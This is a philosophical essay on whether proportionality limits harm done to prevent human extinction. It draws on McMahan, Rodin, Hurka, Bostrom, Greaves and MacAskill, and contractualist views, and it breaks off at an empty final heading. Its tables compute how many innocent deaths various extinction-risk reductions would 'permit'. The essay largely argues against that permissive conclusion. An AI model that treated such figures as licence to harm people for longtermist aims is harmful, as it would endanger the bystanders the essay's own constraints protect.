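# Proportionality when the averted harm is human extinction

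## Proportionality, necessity and the lesser evil

Proportionality is the moral requirement that when people defend themselves or others, the bad effects of what they do must not be excessive in relation to the good they achieve. Philosophers discuss it mostly in the context of self-defence and war, where the good is a life saved or an invasion repelled. Preventing human extinction would be a far greater good than either. Almost any harm looks small beside it, so it is unclear whether proportionality would still forbid anything.

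In a deadly version of a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), Andy is trying to murder Victor. Victor can save himself by throwing a grenade that will stop Andy but also kill Billy, a bystander. May Victor throw it?

### What each test compares

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, distinguishes proportionality from necessity, which legal writers in particular tend to conflate. Suppose Andy will kill Victor unless he is stopped, and Victor can save himself by throwing a grenade that will kill both Andy and Billy. To judge whether throwing the grenade is proportionate, Victor compares it with doing nothing to stop Andy. To judge whether it is necessary, he compares it with other ways of staying alive, such as running away or shooting Andy in the leg. The necessity test counts only options that Victor actually has, so an expert karate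 chop is not an alternative if he never learned karate.

An act can pass the test of proportionality and fail the test of necessity, or the reverse. Suppose a man charges at a woman with a meat cleaver, and she has a flame-thrower and a pistol. Killing him with the flame-thrower would be proportionate, but it would be unnecessary if she is a good enough shot to stop him with a bullet in the leg. If he were instead about to pinch her viciously, and she could stop him only by killing him, killing him would be necessary but wildly disproportionate.

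If a defence is proportionate but unnecessary, the victim can avoid the harm in some other way. McMahan concludes that a victim whose only defence is disproportionate has no permissible defence and must submit. This is easy to accept when the threatened harm is a pinch, but it also means that Victor must let Andy kill him if he has nothing but the grenade and killing Billy is disproportionate.

Some philosophers think this asks too much. Jonathan Quong holds that people may give extra weight to their own lives and the lives of those close to them, and may therefore sometimes kill a person who has done nothing to lose his protection against being killed. Critics reply that such a permission is hard to limit, since it would also seem to let a starving person eat a baby. Even if Quong is right, the permission would add little to the case for killing to prevent extinction. Someone who prevents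 extinction saves her own life, but she may give extra weight only to herself and her family, and everyone else's life counts as before.

"Doing nothing" is also less simple than it sounds, since a state that stays out of a war will do something else with its money and troops. One might compare the war with whatever the state would have done instead. McMahan rejects this, because a state that would otherwise have committed a genocide could then wage any less harmful war and call it proportionate. He counts only the good and bad effects that the defensive act itself causes, including the harms it prevents. Wasted opportunities can still make an act wrong on other grounds. If a war of rescue would save 10,000 people, and the same resources would save 100,000 by wiping out a disease, the war may be impermissible although it is both necessary and proportionate. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy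 is less sure that opportunities stay out of the sum. A woman whose attacker will break her finger, and so keep her from saving a stranger's life, may plausibly hurt him more than a finger alone would warrant.)

### Who has lost their protection

McMahan says in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* that there is a moral presumption against any act that would harm someone, which some justification has to defeat. For Andy the justification is *liability*. Because he is responsible for a wrongful threat, he has lost the right not to be harmed in averting it, whereas Billy has lost no such right. Killing Andy does not wrong him, and nobody owes his family compensation.

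McMahan recognises two limits. Under narrow proportionality, a defender may not inflict more harm on liable people than they are liable to suffer. Wide proportionality, or proportionality for short, limits the harm one may do to bystanders like Billy, and it is stricter. The narrow limit is fairly generous. Victor may hurt Andy more than Andy would have hurt him, and the victim of a murderous gang may kill several of its members, perhaps very many, to save one life.

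Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. On McMahan's view, moral responsibility for an unjustified threat is enough, even without blame. His best-known case is a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. She chose to drive knowing that it carries some risk, so, he argues, the pedestrian may kill her in self-defence. Philosophers who require culpability deny that she is liable. Judith Jarvis Thomson did not require any exercise of agency, so on her view even someone whom the wind blows on top of you may be liable. The dispute matters a great deal for anyone who works on something that might turn out to be dangerous, because it determines whether her position is like Andy's or Billy's.

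On McMahan's account, an act that breaches the wide limit is always wrong, but one that breaches only the narrow limit can still be permissible. Suppose a man is only partly responsible for a threat and is liable to an amount of harm *x*, but stopping the threat means inflicting *x* + *n*. His liability justifies only *x*, so the remaining *n* needs the same justification as harming a bystander.

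### Substantially greater harm

That justification, called the *lesser evil*, permits harming an innocent person because doing so prevents substantially greater harm to others. McMahan warns against taking the label literally, since preventing a slightly greater harm is not enough. For example, he judges it disproportionate for soldiers to save 20 civilians by bombing a military target if the strike will unavoidably kill 10 other civilians.

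A lesser-evil justification requires the harm averted to exceed the harm inflicted by a wide margin because the victim still has a right not to be harmed. Liability removes that right, whereas a lesser-evil justification overrides it. If any net gain could override the right, it would hardly protect anyone. Because the right survives, victims also have a claim to compensation, and some philosophers add that they may fight back.

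The *required ratio* is the number of deaths that an act must prevent, in expectation, for each innocent death it causes. On the simplest way of handling uncertain success, "in expectation" means that a one-in-two chance of saving ten people counts as saving five. An act that kills *k* innocent people and prevents *n* deaths in expectation is proportionate only when *n*/*k* is at least as large as the required ratio. Victor's grenade prevents one death and causes one innocent death, so its ratio is 1, which is too low. If Andy had been attacking a large enough crowd, the grenade might have met the required ratio. The literature contains many figures for how large the crowd would have to be, but none of them was calculated.

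| Innocent people killed | People saved | Saved per death | How the deaths come about | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2 | side effect | disproportionate | McMahan |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | side effect | disproportionate | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | side effect | proportionate | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
| 6 | 100 | about 17 | side effect | disproportionate | McMahan |
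| 5 | 100 | 20 | side effect | proportionate | McMahan |
| 5 | 300 | 60 | means | perhaps disproportionate | McMahan |
| 5 | 10,000 | 2,000 | means | permissible | McMahan |

These numbers are illustrative, and they conflict if taken at face value. Saving five people for each bystander killed is enough in one example, while saving almost seventeen is too few in another. The encyclopedia assumes its figure of five for a story about an elevator, and McMahan calls the precision of his longer series of figures artificial. There is no agreed ratio, but the authors believe it lies well above one.

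They also believe that it varies with how the harm comes about. Killing people as a means to saving others is much harder to justify than killing them as a side effect, which is why McMahan's figures jump at the bottom of the table. Killing is also harder to justify than preventing a rescue. McMahan imagines a strike that saves 20 civilians and kills only 10 enemy soldiers, who double as medics and would each have saved a civilian the next day. Ten civilians die because of this strike, as in the earlier example, but he finds it proportionate.

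Proportionality also depends on the kind of good achieved. Preventing harm does more to offset bystanders' deaths than making well-off people better off does, and McMahan doubts that economic gains to some could ever outweigh the deaths of others.

Ratios also matter to the test of necessity. On the traditional reading, a defensive act is unnecessary only if some other means would do less harm and be at least as likely to succeed. McMahan gives a counterexample in *The Limits of Self-Defense*. Ten culpable people are about to kill 100 innocent ones. A rescuer can kill all ten attackers, with a 99 percent chance of saving the 100, or she can kill one attacker in a way that is certain to save all 100 but will also kill two bystanders. McMahan supposes that killing two bystanders to save 100 people is proportionate. Since no other plan is as likely to work, the second plan passes the traditional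 tests of proportionality and necessity, yet it is the wrong choice. McMahan would instead have the rescuer look for the best trade-off between harm prevented and harm caused.

One method is to treat the less harmful option as the default and ask whether the extra harm of the alternative is proportionate to the extra good it does. The harm to avoid here is harm to bystanders, since the attackers are liable. The default is therefore to kill all ten attackers, which saves 99 people in expectation. The certain plan saves one more person in expectation but kills two bystanders. It looks much better than doing nothing, but it kills more innocent people than it saves when compared with the default.

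### How the two justifications differ

In *Justifying Harm*, David Rodin (2011) argues that liability and lesser-evil justifications draw on the same fourteen factors, even though the first may seem to belong to a morality of rights and the second to a morality of consequences. Eight factors concern the person who poses the threat, including how great and how likely the harm is and how far he is responsible for it. The other six concern the defender, including how much harm she does, whether she intends it, and how likely it is to work. Rodin finds four differences in how the two justifications use these factors.

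Liability requires that someone be responsible for violating a right, even if the violation does no harm. A client who has forbidden a certain trade may stop his adviser from making it, even if this does the adviser some harm and the trade would have made the client richer. A lesser-evil justification requires some probability of a future harm. Everything else on the list only affects how large the evil is on each side.

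Numbers also matter differently under liability and lesser-evil justifications. Liability is judged attacker by attacker, so a person may kill any number of attackers if each is liable to lethal harm. Under a lesser-evil justification, the deaths are added together, and even the deaths of liable people have some weight. Rodin applies this to McMahan's example of 500 soldiers who hold ten innocent people prisoner. He argues that even if each soldier is liable to lethal harm, killing all 500 would be wrong because the total harm is too great an evil to set against the freedom of ten people.

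Effects on third parties are mostly irrelevant to liability. If Andy were a surgeon with five patients who would die without him, he would be just as liable, but those patients would count in a lesser-evil justification. Rodin excludes benefits that depend on the harm being justified. In his example, a surgeon drives through town at 200 miles per hour to be home on time, reasoning that if he runs someone over, he can use the organs to save a patient. The patient's life cannot offset the risk, because saving it would depend on running someone over. If he were instead speeding home to fetch his wife so that she could perform a lifesaving operation, the life she would save could count.

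Finally, some factors, such as the probability of harm, work as a sliding scale in one setting and as a threshold in another. Someone who threatens to cost you $1,000 is liable to lose $1,000, or $500 if the loss is only 50 percent likely. But you may use lethal force against a man who makes you play Russian roulette, even if only one chamber in ten is loaded. Rodin's explanation is that lost money can be repaid but the dead cannot be compensated, so it is unreasonable to tell a victim who may die to wait and claim damages.

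Rodin is strict about bystanders for the same reason. Someone whose right is justifiably infringed normally keeps a claim to compensation, but a person who has been killed cannot collect it. He concludes that intentionally killing an innocent person as the lesser evil is never or almost never permissible, and that commanders in war have been far too ready to kill civilians as a side effect. McMahan permits such killing when much less is at stake, and would allow killing five people as a means of saving 10,000. Philosophers also disagree about whether any such constraint holds however much is at stake.

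### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction is the end of the human species. The wider term *existential catastrophe* also covers any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which the survivors never recover or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever remove.

The difference affects which harms one can include in the ratio. A sudden extinction would kill everyone alive, more than eight billion people, and those deaths count even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. A permanent tyranny might kill comparatively few. Extinction need not involve killing either, since the species would also end if people stopped having children. In both of these cases, most of the loss either falls on people who do not yet exist or consists in their never existing, and a lesser-evil justification for killing bystanders would have to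 rest mainly on that loss.

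## The argument that extinction makes proportionality empty

The more harm an act prevents, the easier it is to give a lesser-evil justification for it. Victor may not kill Billy to save his own life, but McMahan would let someone kill five innocent people to save 10,000. If humanity went extinct, about 8 billion people would die and no later generations would exist. If saving 10,000 people can justify killing five, saving everyone would seem to justify anything.

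Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Harming innocent people is proportionate if the expected good exceeds the harm by at least the required ratio.
2. Extinction is worse than any lesser harm by more than that ratio.
3. Discounting for the chance that an act will fail to prevent extinction does not close the gap.
4. Therefore, every harm short of extinction is proportionate when it serves to prevent extinction.

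### The premises

So far the required ratio has been a minimum, so an act that falls short of it is disproportionate. The argument also needs the converse as a premise: an act that meets the ratio is proportionate. McMahan comes close to this premise in *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014). Some moral theories include constraints, which are rules against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would have better results. He writes that unless such a theory is absolutist, its constraint against harming people can give way when obeying it would have substantially worse consequences. He applies this even to harming someone intentionally as a means, although more must then be at stake. Rodin, who rules out nearly all intentional killing of innocent people, would reject the premise for such killings.

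The premise also assumes that the good in question is the kind that can offset harm, and some goods cannot. McMahan credits Thomas Hurka with two examples, the exhilaration soldiers may feel in combat and the great art a war may inspire. Neither makes up for the death of a bystander. Saving people's lives obviously counts, but it is disputed whether the existence of future people also counts, and most of the large numbers below depend on counting it.

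The classic case for thinking extinction far worse than lesser disasters comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors. He believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago.

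Parfit's ranking alone does not establish the premise. It implies only that extinction is more than twice as bad as killing 99 percent of humanity, because the step from 99 percent to 100 percent is the larger of the two steps. If the required ratio is 1,000, extinction would have to be 1,000 times as bad. Parfit's reason for the ranking could support a multiple of that size, but only if the lost future is very large and all of it counts.

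*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, treats extinction as the harm caused rather than the harm averted. It considers whether deaths caused by AI could be proportionate to a legitimate aim, and concludes that no aim, including medical research and national defence, could justify developing AI if humanity lost control of it and died out. This conclusion does not quite imply that preventing extinction justifies everything, because causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it.

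The premise also needs an exception for other existential catastrophes, because extinction is not 1,000 times worse than a permanent collapse or tyranny. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), adds the example of climate change that permanently shrinks the population the Earth can support. The argument therefore cannot justify imposing a permanent tyranny to prevent extinction, and its conclusion should cover only harms from which humanity could recover.

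The remaining premise is about uncertainty. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction divides the expected good by a million. Whether enough is left depends on how many lives are at stake, so checking the premise requires numbers.

### The calculation

Let *N* be the number of lives that extinction would cost. Let *p* be the *net risk reduction*, which is the probability of extinction without the act minus the probability of extinction with it. The act then saves *p* × *N* lives in expectation. If *R* is the required ratio and *k* is the number of innocent people the act kills, the act is proportionate when *pN*/*k* is at least *R*. The largest number of people it may kill is therefore:

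*k* = *pN*/*R*

The table below uses a required ratio of 1,000, which is an arbitrary figure. It is far above the 20 that McMahan accepts when the deaths are a side effect, and half the 2,000 he accepts when they are a means.

| Net risk reduction | Counting 8 billion living people | Counting 100 trillion (10¹⁴) future people | Counting 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain prevention of certain extinction | 8 million deaths | no limit | no limit |
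| 10 percentage points | 800,000 deaths | no limit | no limit |
| 1 percentage point | 80,000 deaths | 1 billion deaths | no limit |
| 1 in a million | 8 deaths | 100,000 deaths | 10 million deaths |
| Reduction at which the limit disappears | never | 8 percentage points | 0.08 percentage points |

"No limit" means that the formula would permit more deaths than there are people alive. If *k* is 8 billion and the ratio is 1,000, the act must save 8 trillion lives in expectation. That is 8 percent of 100 trillion future people, so reducing the risk of extinction by about 8 percentage points would permit any harm short of extinction. With 10¹⁶ future people, a reduction of about 0.08 points would be enough.

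If only living people count, the argument fails at its second premise. Suppose an act must save a thousand people for each person it kills. Killing 9 million people is then disproportionate even if it is certain to save everyone else, though it falls far short of extinction. Any required ratio above 1 forbids some harms short of extinction, because the people saved can outnumber those killed by that ratio only if those killed are a small enough share of the living. But the thousand-to-one ratio still permits killing 8 million people, which is an enormous number, and someone could find that alarming without giving any weight to future generations.

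Doubling the ratio to 2,000 halves the number of deaths permitted in every case. Removing the limit when 100 trillion people are at stake would then take a reduction in extinction risk of 16 percentage points rather than 8. At McMahan's ratio of 20 for side effects, a reduction of 0.16 points would be enough.

Requiring a high enough ratio of people saved to bystanders killed blocks the conclusion. Since 100 trillion future people is 12,500 times the 8 billion alive today, any ratio above 12,500 makes some harm short of extinction disproportionate, even when prevention is certain. With 10¹⁶ future people, the ratio would have to exceed 1.25 million. But the same ratio would also apply to ordinary emergencies. At 12,500, killing one bystander as a side effect of saving 10,000 people would be disproportionate, a much stricter limit than any McMahan accepts.

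The formula is least plausible where it permits the most deaths. Killing several billion people would wreck the societies that are supposed to produce the enormous future, and might itself cause extinction, so it could hardly reduce the net risk by much. The "no limit" cells show what would be proportionate if an act had the stated effect, but many acts on that scale could not have that effect.

### Where the large numbers come from

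In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) gives the best-known estimate of what a small reduction in existential risk is worth. He assumes, with Parfit, that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years, and adds that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a hundred years each. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would therefore save an expected 100 million lives. Bostrom concludes that this reduction is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

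For this calculation, Bostrom also assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. He calls this the simplest case and says that the assumptions could be relaxed.

If we applied Bostrom's figure to proportionality at a ratio of 1,000, it would be permissible to kill 100,000 innocent people to reduce the risk by one millionth of one percentage point. Bostrom does not draw that conclusion. He compares reducing the risk with other ways of benefiting people, such as saving a billion lives, and he recommends maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends.

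Bostrom regards 10¹⁶ as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With both included, he arrives at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even if that figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, he values a risk reduction of 1 in 10²⁰ at 10²⁰ lives. (This understates his own case, since his figures multiply out to 10³⁰ lives.)

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use three estimates of the expected number of future people, which is the average over possible futures weighted by how likely each one is.

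- **Restricted estimate: 10¹⁴.** Humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammalian species might last, with 10 billion lives per century. Greaves and MacAskill give no weight here to digital minds or space settlement.
- **Low estimate: 10¹⁸.** This could come from a one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans spread through the Solar System, where they might live 10²⁷ lives in total.
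- **Main estimate: 10²⁴.** Greaves and MacAskill regard this as the least that a reasonable estimate could be. A 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would by itself contribute 10³².

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper also gets an expected 100 trillion lives by supposing a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with at least 10 billion lives per century. So even the restricted estimate does not require confidence that humanity has a long future.

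Large futures dominate these averages. A 50 percent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if the default forecast is 10 billion lives per century for a million years, adding a 1 percent chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years makes the expected number about 100 times larger. So someone who thinks the high estimates are probably wrong can still get an enormous average.

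Greaves and MacAskill value reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point at a million lives on their restricted estimate and 10¹⁶ lives on their main one. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. Together, these figures imply that the spending would reduce the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which looks for asteroids that might hit the Earth, had cost $71 million by 2012, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of its effect implies a reduction of about 1 in 3 billion.

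Suppose a harmful act reduced the risk by as much as the AI spending. At a ratio of 1,000, it could kill 80 people and still be proportionate if only the living count, a million on the restricted estimate, and everyone on the low estimate. An act with the effect of the asteroid survey would save about three living people in expectation, too few to justify killing anyone. It could kill about 35 people on the restricted estimate and about 350,000 on the low estimate. These differences come almost entirely from the number of future people counted.

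Greaves and MacAskill compare benefits to the far future that are attainable without net harm in the near future, and they do not argue for killing anybody. Their claims about what people ought to do are restricted to decisions that involve no serious constraints, such as where to donate and what career to choose. Emma Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, stresses that even in these decisions, showing that an option would do the most good does not show that anyone is obliged to choose it. The argument about proportionality requires a larger step, from the claim that reducing the risk is extremely valuable to the claim that one may kill innocent people to do it.

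### Three meanings of "empty"

Someone who calls the proportionality test empty might mean that it forbids nothing, that it cannot rank the options, or that it gives no usable guidance. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true when another is false.

The numbered argument is meant to show that the test forbids nothing short of extinction, but the table supports this only for some combinations of risk reduction and future population. With 100 trillion future people, an act that reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million may kill 100,000 people but not 200,000, so the test is extremely permissive but still sets a limit. The limit disappears only when the risk reduction is large enough for the population at stake, or when the estimate of that population is as high as 10²⁴. On that estimate, which is the main one, a reduction of 8 in a trillion is enough to remove the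 limit.

The complaint about ranking is true, but it has little to do with extinction. Suppose two plans would each lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but one would kill 1,000 people and the other a million. With 100 trillion people at stake, both are proportionate, and the test gives no reason to choose the less deadly one. The same is true in ordinary emergencies. If Andy is attacking a crowd of thousands, a grenade that kills one bystander and a grenade that kills two may both be proportionate, and the choice between them is a matter of necessity.

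A test can also have a definite limit that nobody can locate. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is little objective guidance on the key probabilities and values. They consider a sceptic who accepts only the restricted estimate of 100 trillion future people, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 percent, and thinks that spending $1 billion would reduce that probability by only 0.001 percent of its size. For this sceptic, the spending lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the test would allow a harmful act with the same effect to kill 10 people. The test would allow the act to kill everyone if we instead used Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI and their main estimate of the future population.

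Greaves and MacAskill call the sceptic's combination of numbers unreasonable, though they acknowledge this is contentious. Even if they are right, reasonable estimates may still differ by many orders of magnitude. A commander deciding whether a strike may kill 50 civilians can often form some idea of what the strike would achieve. But someone told that the limit on an act to prevent extinction is either 10 deaths or 8 billion has learned almost nothing about what she may do.

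This last complaint does not support the claim that every harm is permissible. An act may be disproportionate even if nobody can tell whether it is. There is a presumption against harming people, so someone who cannot show that the expected good is large enough has not yet justified the harm.

### What necessity still forbids

Even if proportionality allowed any harm in order to prevent extinction, the harm would still have to be necessary. The necessity requirement is why the woman with the flame-thrower may not burn her attacker to death when a bullet in the leg would stop him.

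This reasoning applies however large the good is. If two plans would reduce the risk of extinction by the same amount and only one would kill people, nobody may choose the lethal plan. Cruelty, revenge and killing that does nothing to reduce that risk remain forbidden for the same reason.

Greaves and MacAskill rely partly on necessity to argue that their view would not justify atrocities. They suppose, for example, that the French Revolution did long-term good by making the world more liberal and democratic. They argue that this would not justify the guillotine, because France could have achieved liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. They think some other option would almost always do a similar amount of long-term good without violating a serious constraint. They also suggest that constraints against atrocities may be absolute or nearly so, which would protect people even where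 no such option exists.

The necessity test alone does not protect the people who would be killed. If the least harmful way of preventing extinction kills a billion people, the test permits it. Whether someone may be killed then depends on what other options the agent actually has. A government's lethal method may become necessary because the government neglected to develop a harmless one. People therefore need the protection of proportionality when there are no alternatives. McMahan thinks it imperative that the law be able to condemn some wars, such as those likely to involve nuclear weapons, even when they are necessary for a just and important cause.

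Necessity is also a weak constraint when the alternatives are not equally effective. Suppose one plan harms nobody and lowers the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, while another kills a million people and lowers it by 10.1. On the traditional reading, necessity does not rule out the lethal plan, because the harmless one is less likely to succeed. McMahan instead proposes looking for the best trade-off, which here means asking whether a million deaths are proportionate to the extra 0.1 points.

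But that question brings back the calculation that necessity was supposed to restrain. With 100 trillion future people, an advantage of 0.1 percentage points saves 100 billion lives in expectation, or 100,000 for each person killed. That far exceeds a required ratio of 1,000, which the lethal plan would meet with an advantage of only one thousandth of a percentage point. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same 0.1 points saves 8 million lives in expectation, or eight for each person killed, which is too few. The plan would then need an advantage of 12.5 percentage points to justify killing a million people.

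## Whether future people count in the balance

If an act must save 1,000 expected lives for each person it kills, then one that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point may kill up to 80,000 people if only the living count, and up to a billion if 100 trillion future people count too. Even if those future people would have good lives, it does not follow that anyone may kill to bring them into existence.

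### Goods that cannot justify killing

Some writers on war, including James Turner Johnson, call a war proportionate if its total good effects outweigh its total bad ones. Thomas Hurka (2005), in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, argues that this counts too many goods. Suppose a country with a just cause for war is also in a recession that the war would end, as the Second World War ended the Depression. The recovery would be a real benefit, but Hurka thinks it could not make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. He says the same about faster scientific progress. He counts only the goods contained in the war's just causes, such as stopping an invasion or a genocide.

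Hurka divides just causes into two kinds. A sufficient cause, such as resisting aggression, can justify war by itself. A contributing cause, such as deterring future aggressors, only adds to the case once a sufficient cause exists, though it may add most of the weight. The Falkland Islands had few inhabitants when Argentina invaded them in 1982, and Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) suggests that deterrence may have done more than the islands themselves to make Britain's war proportionate.

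Economic goods can count too, depending on how the war produces them. Hurka thinks that if Saddam Hussein had seized Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and driven up the price of oil, sparing the world economy would have strengthened the case for war. That benefit would have come from ending the occupations, whereas a boom in arms production comes only from the means of fighting.

Hurka sets no time limit on relevant goods, so benefits to future people can count even though those people will live later. If defending a country will keep its citizens self-governing a century from now, that helps make the defence proportionate, and a war that really ended all war would have an enormous amount in its favour. He also restricts the relevant bad effects much less than the good ones. For example, damage to the economy counts against a war, even though a boost to the economy does not count for it.

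McMahan shares many of these verdicts but explains them differently. In his view, an aggressor is liable to be harmed only to put right what he is responsible for, and he is not responsible for a third country's weak arms sales. When the victims are bystanders, McMahan thinks it makes no difference whether an economic benefit comes from the fighting or from the victory. The benefit can offset an economic loss to the same people, but probably not somebody else's death. For example, if a war has raised an arms dealer's sales, that gain can offset his loss when a strike destroys his stock of weapons.

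McMahan also thinks that some harms have no weight, because people have no right to be spared them. If a law's threat of punishment stops a man from molesting children, his frustration does not count as a reason against the law.

Later generations would exist because the act had achieved its aim, so they pass Hurka's causal test. It is unclear whether their existence is the right type of good or resembles the economic recovery, which is valuable but cannot justify killing.

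### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes *going extinct*, the process of dying out, from *being extinct*, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it involves suffering or early death. On what Torres calls equivalence views, that is all that is bad about extinction. On further-loss views, being extinct is bad as well. (There are also philosophers who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring that about.)

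The distinction matters to Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills another 80 million. If only deaths matter, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as large as the step from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was larger. For that to be true, being extinct must be worse than another 7.84 billion deaths. An equivalence theorist would say that extinction gets no worse after the last person has died.

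Torres holds an equivalence view, but adds that going extinct might involve unusual suffering. People in a disaster often comfort each other with the thought that it is not the end of the world, and the last generation could not do this. That is a reason to give extra weight to the harm done to people living at the time, but it would hardly make that harm thousands of times greater.

In most extinction scenarios, billions of deaths and the loss of later generations occur together. To separate them, suppose that everyone alive freely decides to have no children, and that the last person will die peacefully in about 120 years. A broadcast would change enough minds to keep the species going, but building the transmitter will kill a million bystanders. Nobody will die early without the transmitter, so the case for building it depends almost entirely on future people.

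### Counting future lives in full

If lost future lives count as much as the deaths of living people, building the transmitter is proportionate. With 100 trillion lives at stake, it would create 100 million people for each person it killed. Bostrom counts lives this way in his simplest case.

The same reasoning applies on a small scale, where it is harder to accept. Suppose a government could add a fertility drug to the water supply that would lead to 10,000 extra births but kill one person who is allergic to it. If each extra life counted like a life saved, this would be proportionate at a ratio of 1,000. Most people would think this plainly wrong, even if all 10,000 children would have good lives. They might well accept a similar death if the drug cured 10,000 people of a fatal disease.

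A defender could answer that later generations matter most when there would otherwise be none, whereas 10,000 more people make little difference to a world that already has billions. But this answer gives up multiplying by the number of future people, which is what made extinction seem so bad. If what matters is that humanity continues, the value does not double when the number of future people doubles, and a figure like 10¹⁶ has no direct bearing on how many people one may kill.

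The defender can instead accept the result about the fertility drug and reply that giving future lives no weight has an unwelcome implication. If being extinct is no loss, there is nothing to regret when humanity chooses to die out. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Even someone who finds that exaggerated may believe that something of great value would be lost. One can believe this and still deny that anyone may kill to preserve it.

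### Reasons to benefit but not to kill

On this intermediate position, the prospect of future lives gives us reasons to spend money and make sacrifices, but cannot justify killing a bystander. McMahan's distinction between preventing harm and making well-off people better off lends it some support. Creating a happy person does not rescue that person from anything, so it seems closer to making someone better off. However, McMahan's examples are about wars, and applying the distinction to people who might never exist extends it beyond those cases.

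Giving future lives less weight would not be enough. If each future person counted a thousandth as much as a living person, 100 trillion future people would count as much as 100 billion living ones, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify killing about a million people. That is a thousandth of the number if future lives had full weight, but 13 times the number if only living people counted. With an estimate of 10²⁴ future people, there would be no limit even with this discount. The intermediate position therefore has to leave future lives out of the sum altogether when averting the harm requires killing, as Hurka does with economic recovery.

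Hurka's idea of contributing causes makes this exclusion harder to defend. A threat of extinction is usually a threat to kill everyone alive, and preventing that is surely a sufficient reason for some harmful acts. Preventing the loss of later generations could then perhaps count as a contributing cause, as deterrence did in the Falklands, and supply nearly all the weight in favor of the act.

McMahan once argued against such additions on the grounds that if a good is of the wrong type to justify war, it makes no sense for it to help do so by counting towards proportionality. He has since withdrawn this argument and offers a counterexample in which a government censors the press, rigs elections, bans strikes and restricts religion. None of these wrongs is serious enough to make the government's members liable to be killed, but responsibility for all of them together might make them liable.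 Ending all the wrongs could therefore be a just cause for war even though ending any single one could not.

The counterexample does not settle the matter for bystanders. It depends on adding up what the members of the government are responsible for, and bystanders are responsible for none of it. Each item on the list is also a wrong done to somebody, but it is doubtful that never existing wrongs, or even harms, anyone. If it does not, preventing the loss of future generations seems less like deterrence, which counts toward proportionality, and more like the soldiers' enjoyment of combat, which does not count even in a just war.

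This leaves a sharp line between what may justify great expense and what may justify killing. Someone could reasonably ask why a good worth trillions of dollars does not justify killing one person. The recession example suggests an answer. Governments spend vast sums on economic growth, but few people think they may kill bystanders for it.

### People who never exist

Contractualism, a moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, gives a reason for drawing the line there. Roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and people's reasons for rejecting a principle must come from what it would mean for someone. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies this to human extinction and considers four possible reasons why it would be wrong:

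- it would prevent many people from being born;
- it would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation;
- it would cause existing people pain or death;
- it would cause them psychological trauma.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because a person who is never born cannot object and no individual has a complaint about the loss of civilisation in itself. On her view, extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on people who exist.

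In the transmitter case, each of the million bystanders can object to being killed. If nobody builds the transmitter, the people who would have been born will never exist, so they cannot complain. A contractualist would therefore not build it.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who argue along similar lines, assume that merely possible people cannot be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to be created. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that nothing in these moral theories requires the assumption. They draw on Parfit's view that being brought into existence can benefit a person even if never existing would not have been worse for that person. If Parfit is right, possible people might have claims to exist.

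A contractualist could grant that existence is a benefit and still deny that possible people have a claim to it. Victor loses out if someone fails to save him, but when someone fails to create a child, no child has lost out, however good the life would have been. Even if possible people did have claims, a contractualist would normally compare each one individually with a bystander's very strong claim not to be killed. Whether a great many weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one is a separate dispute.

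Contractualists can count some people who are not yet born. If someone buries a bomb that will explode in 200 years, the people it kills will have as much to complain about as anyone alive today. So if an extinction event would strike in 200 years, contractualists count the people it would kill then, but not the generations that would have followed them. The number of complaints is therefore about the size of one population, and the permitted harm stays close to the figures for living people only.

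### Losses that do not depend on numbers

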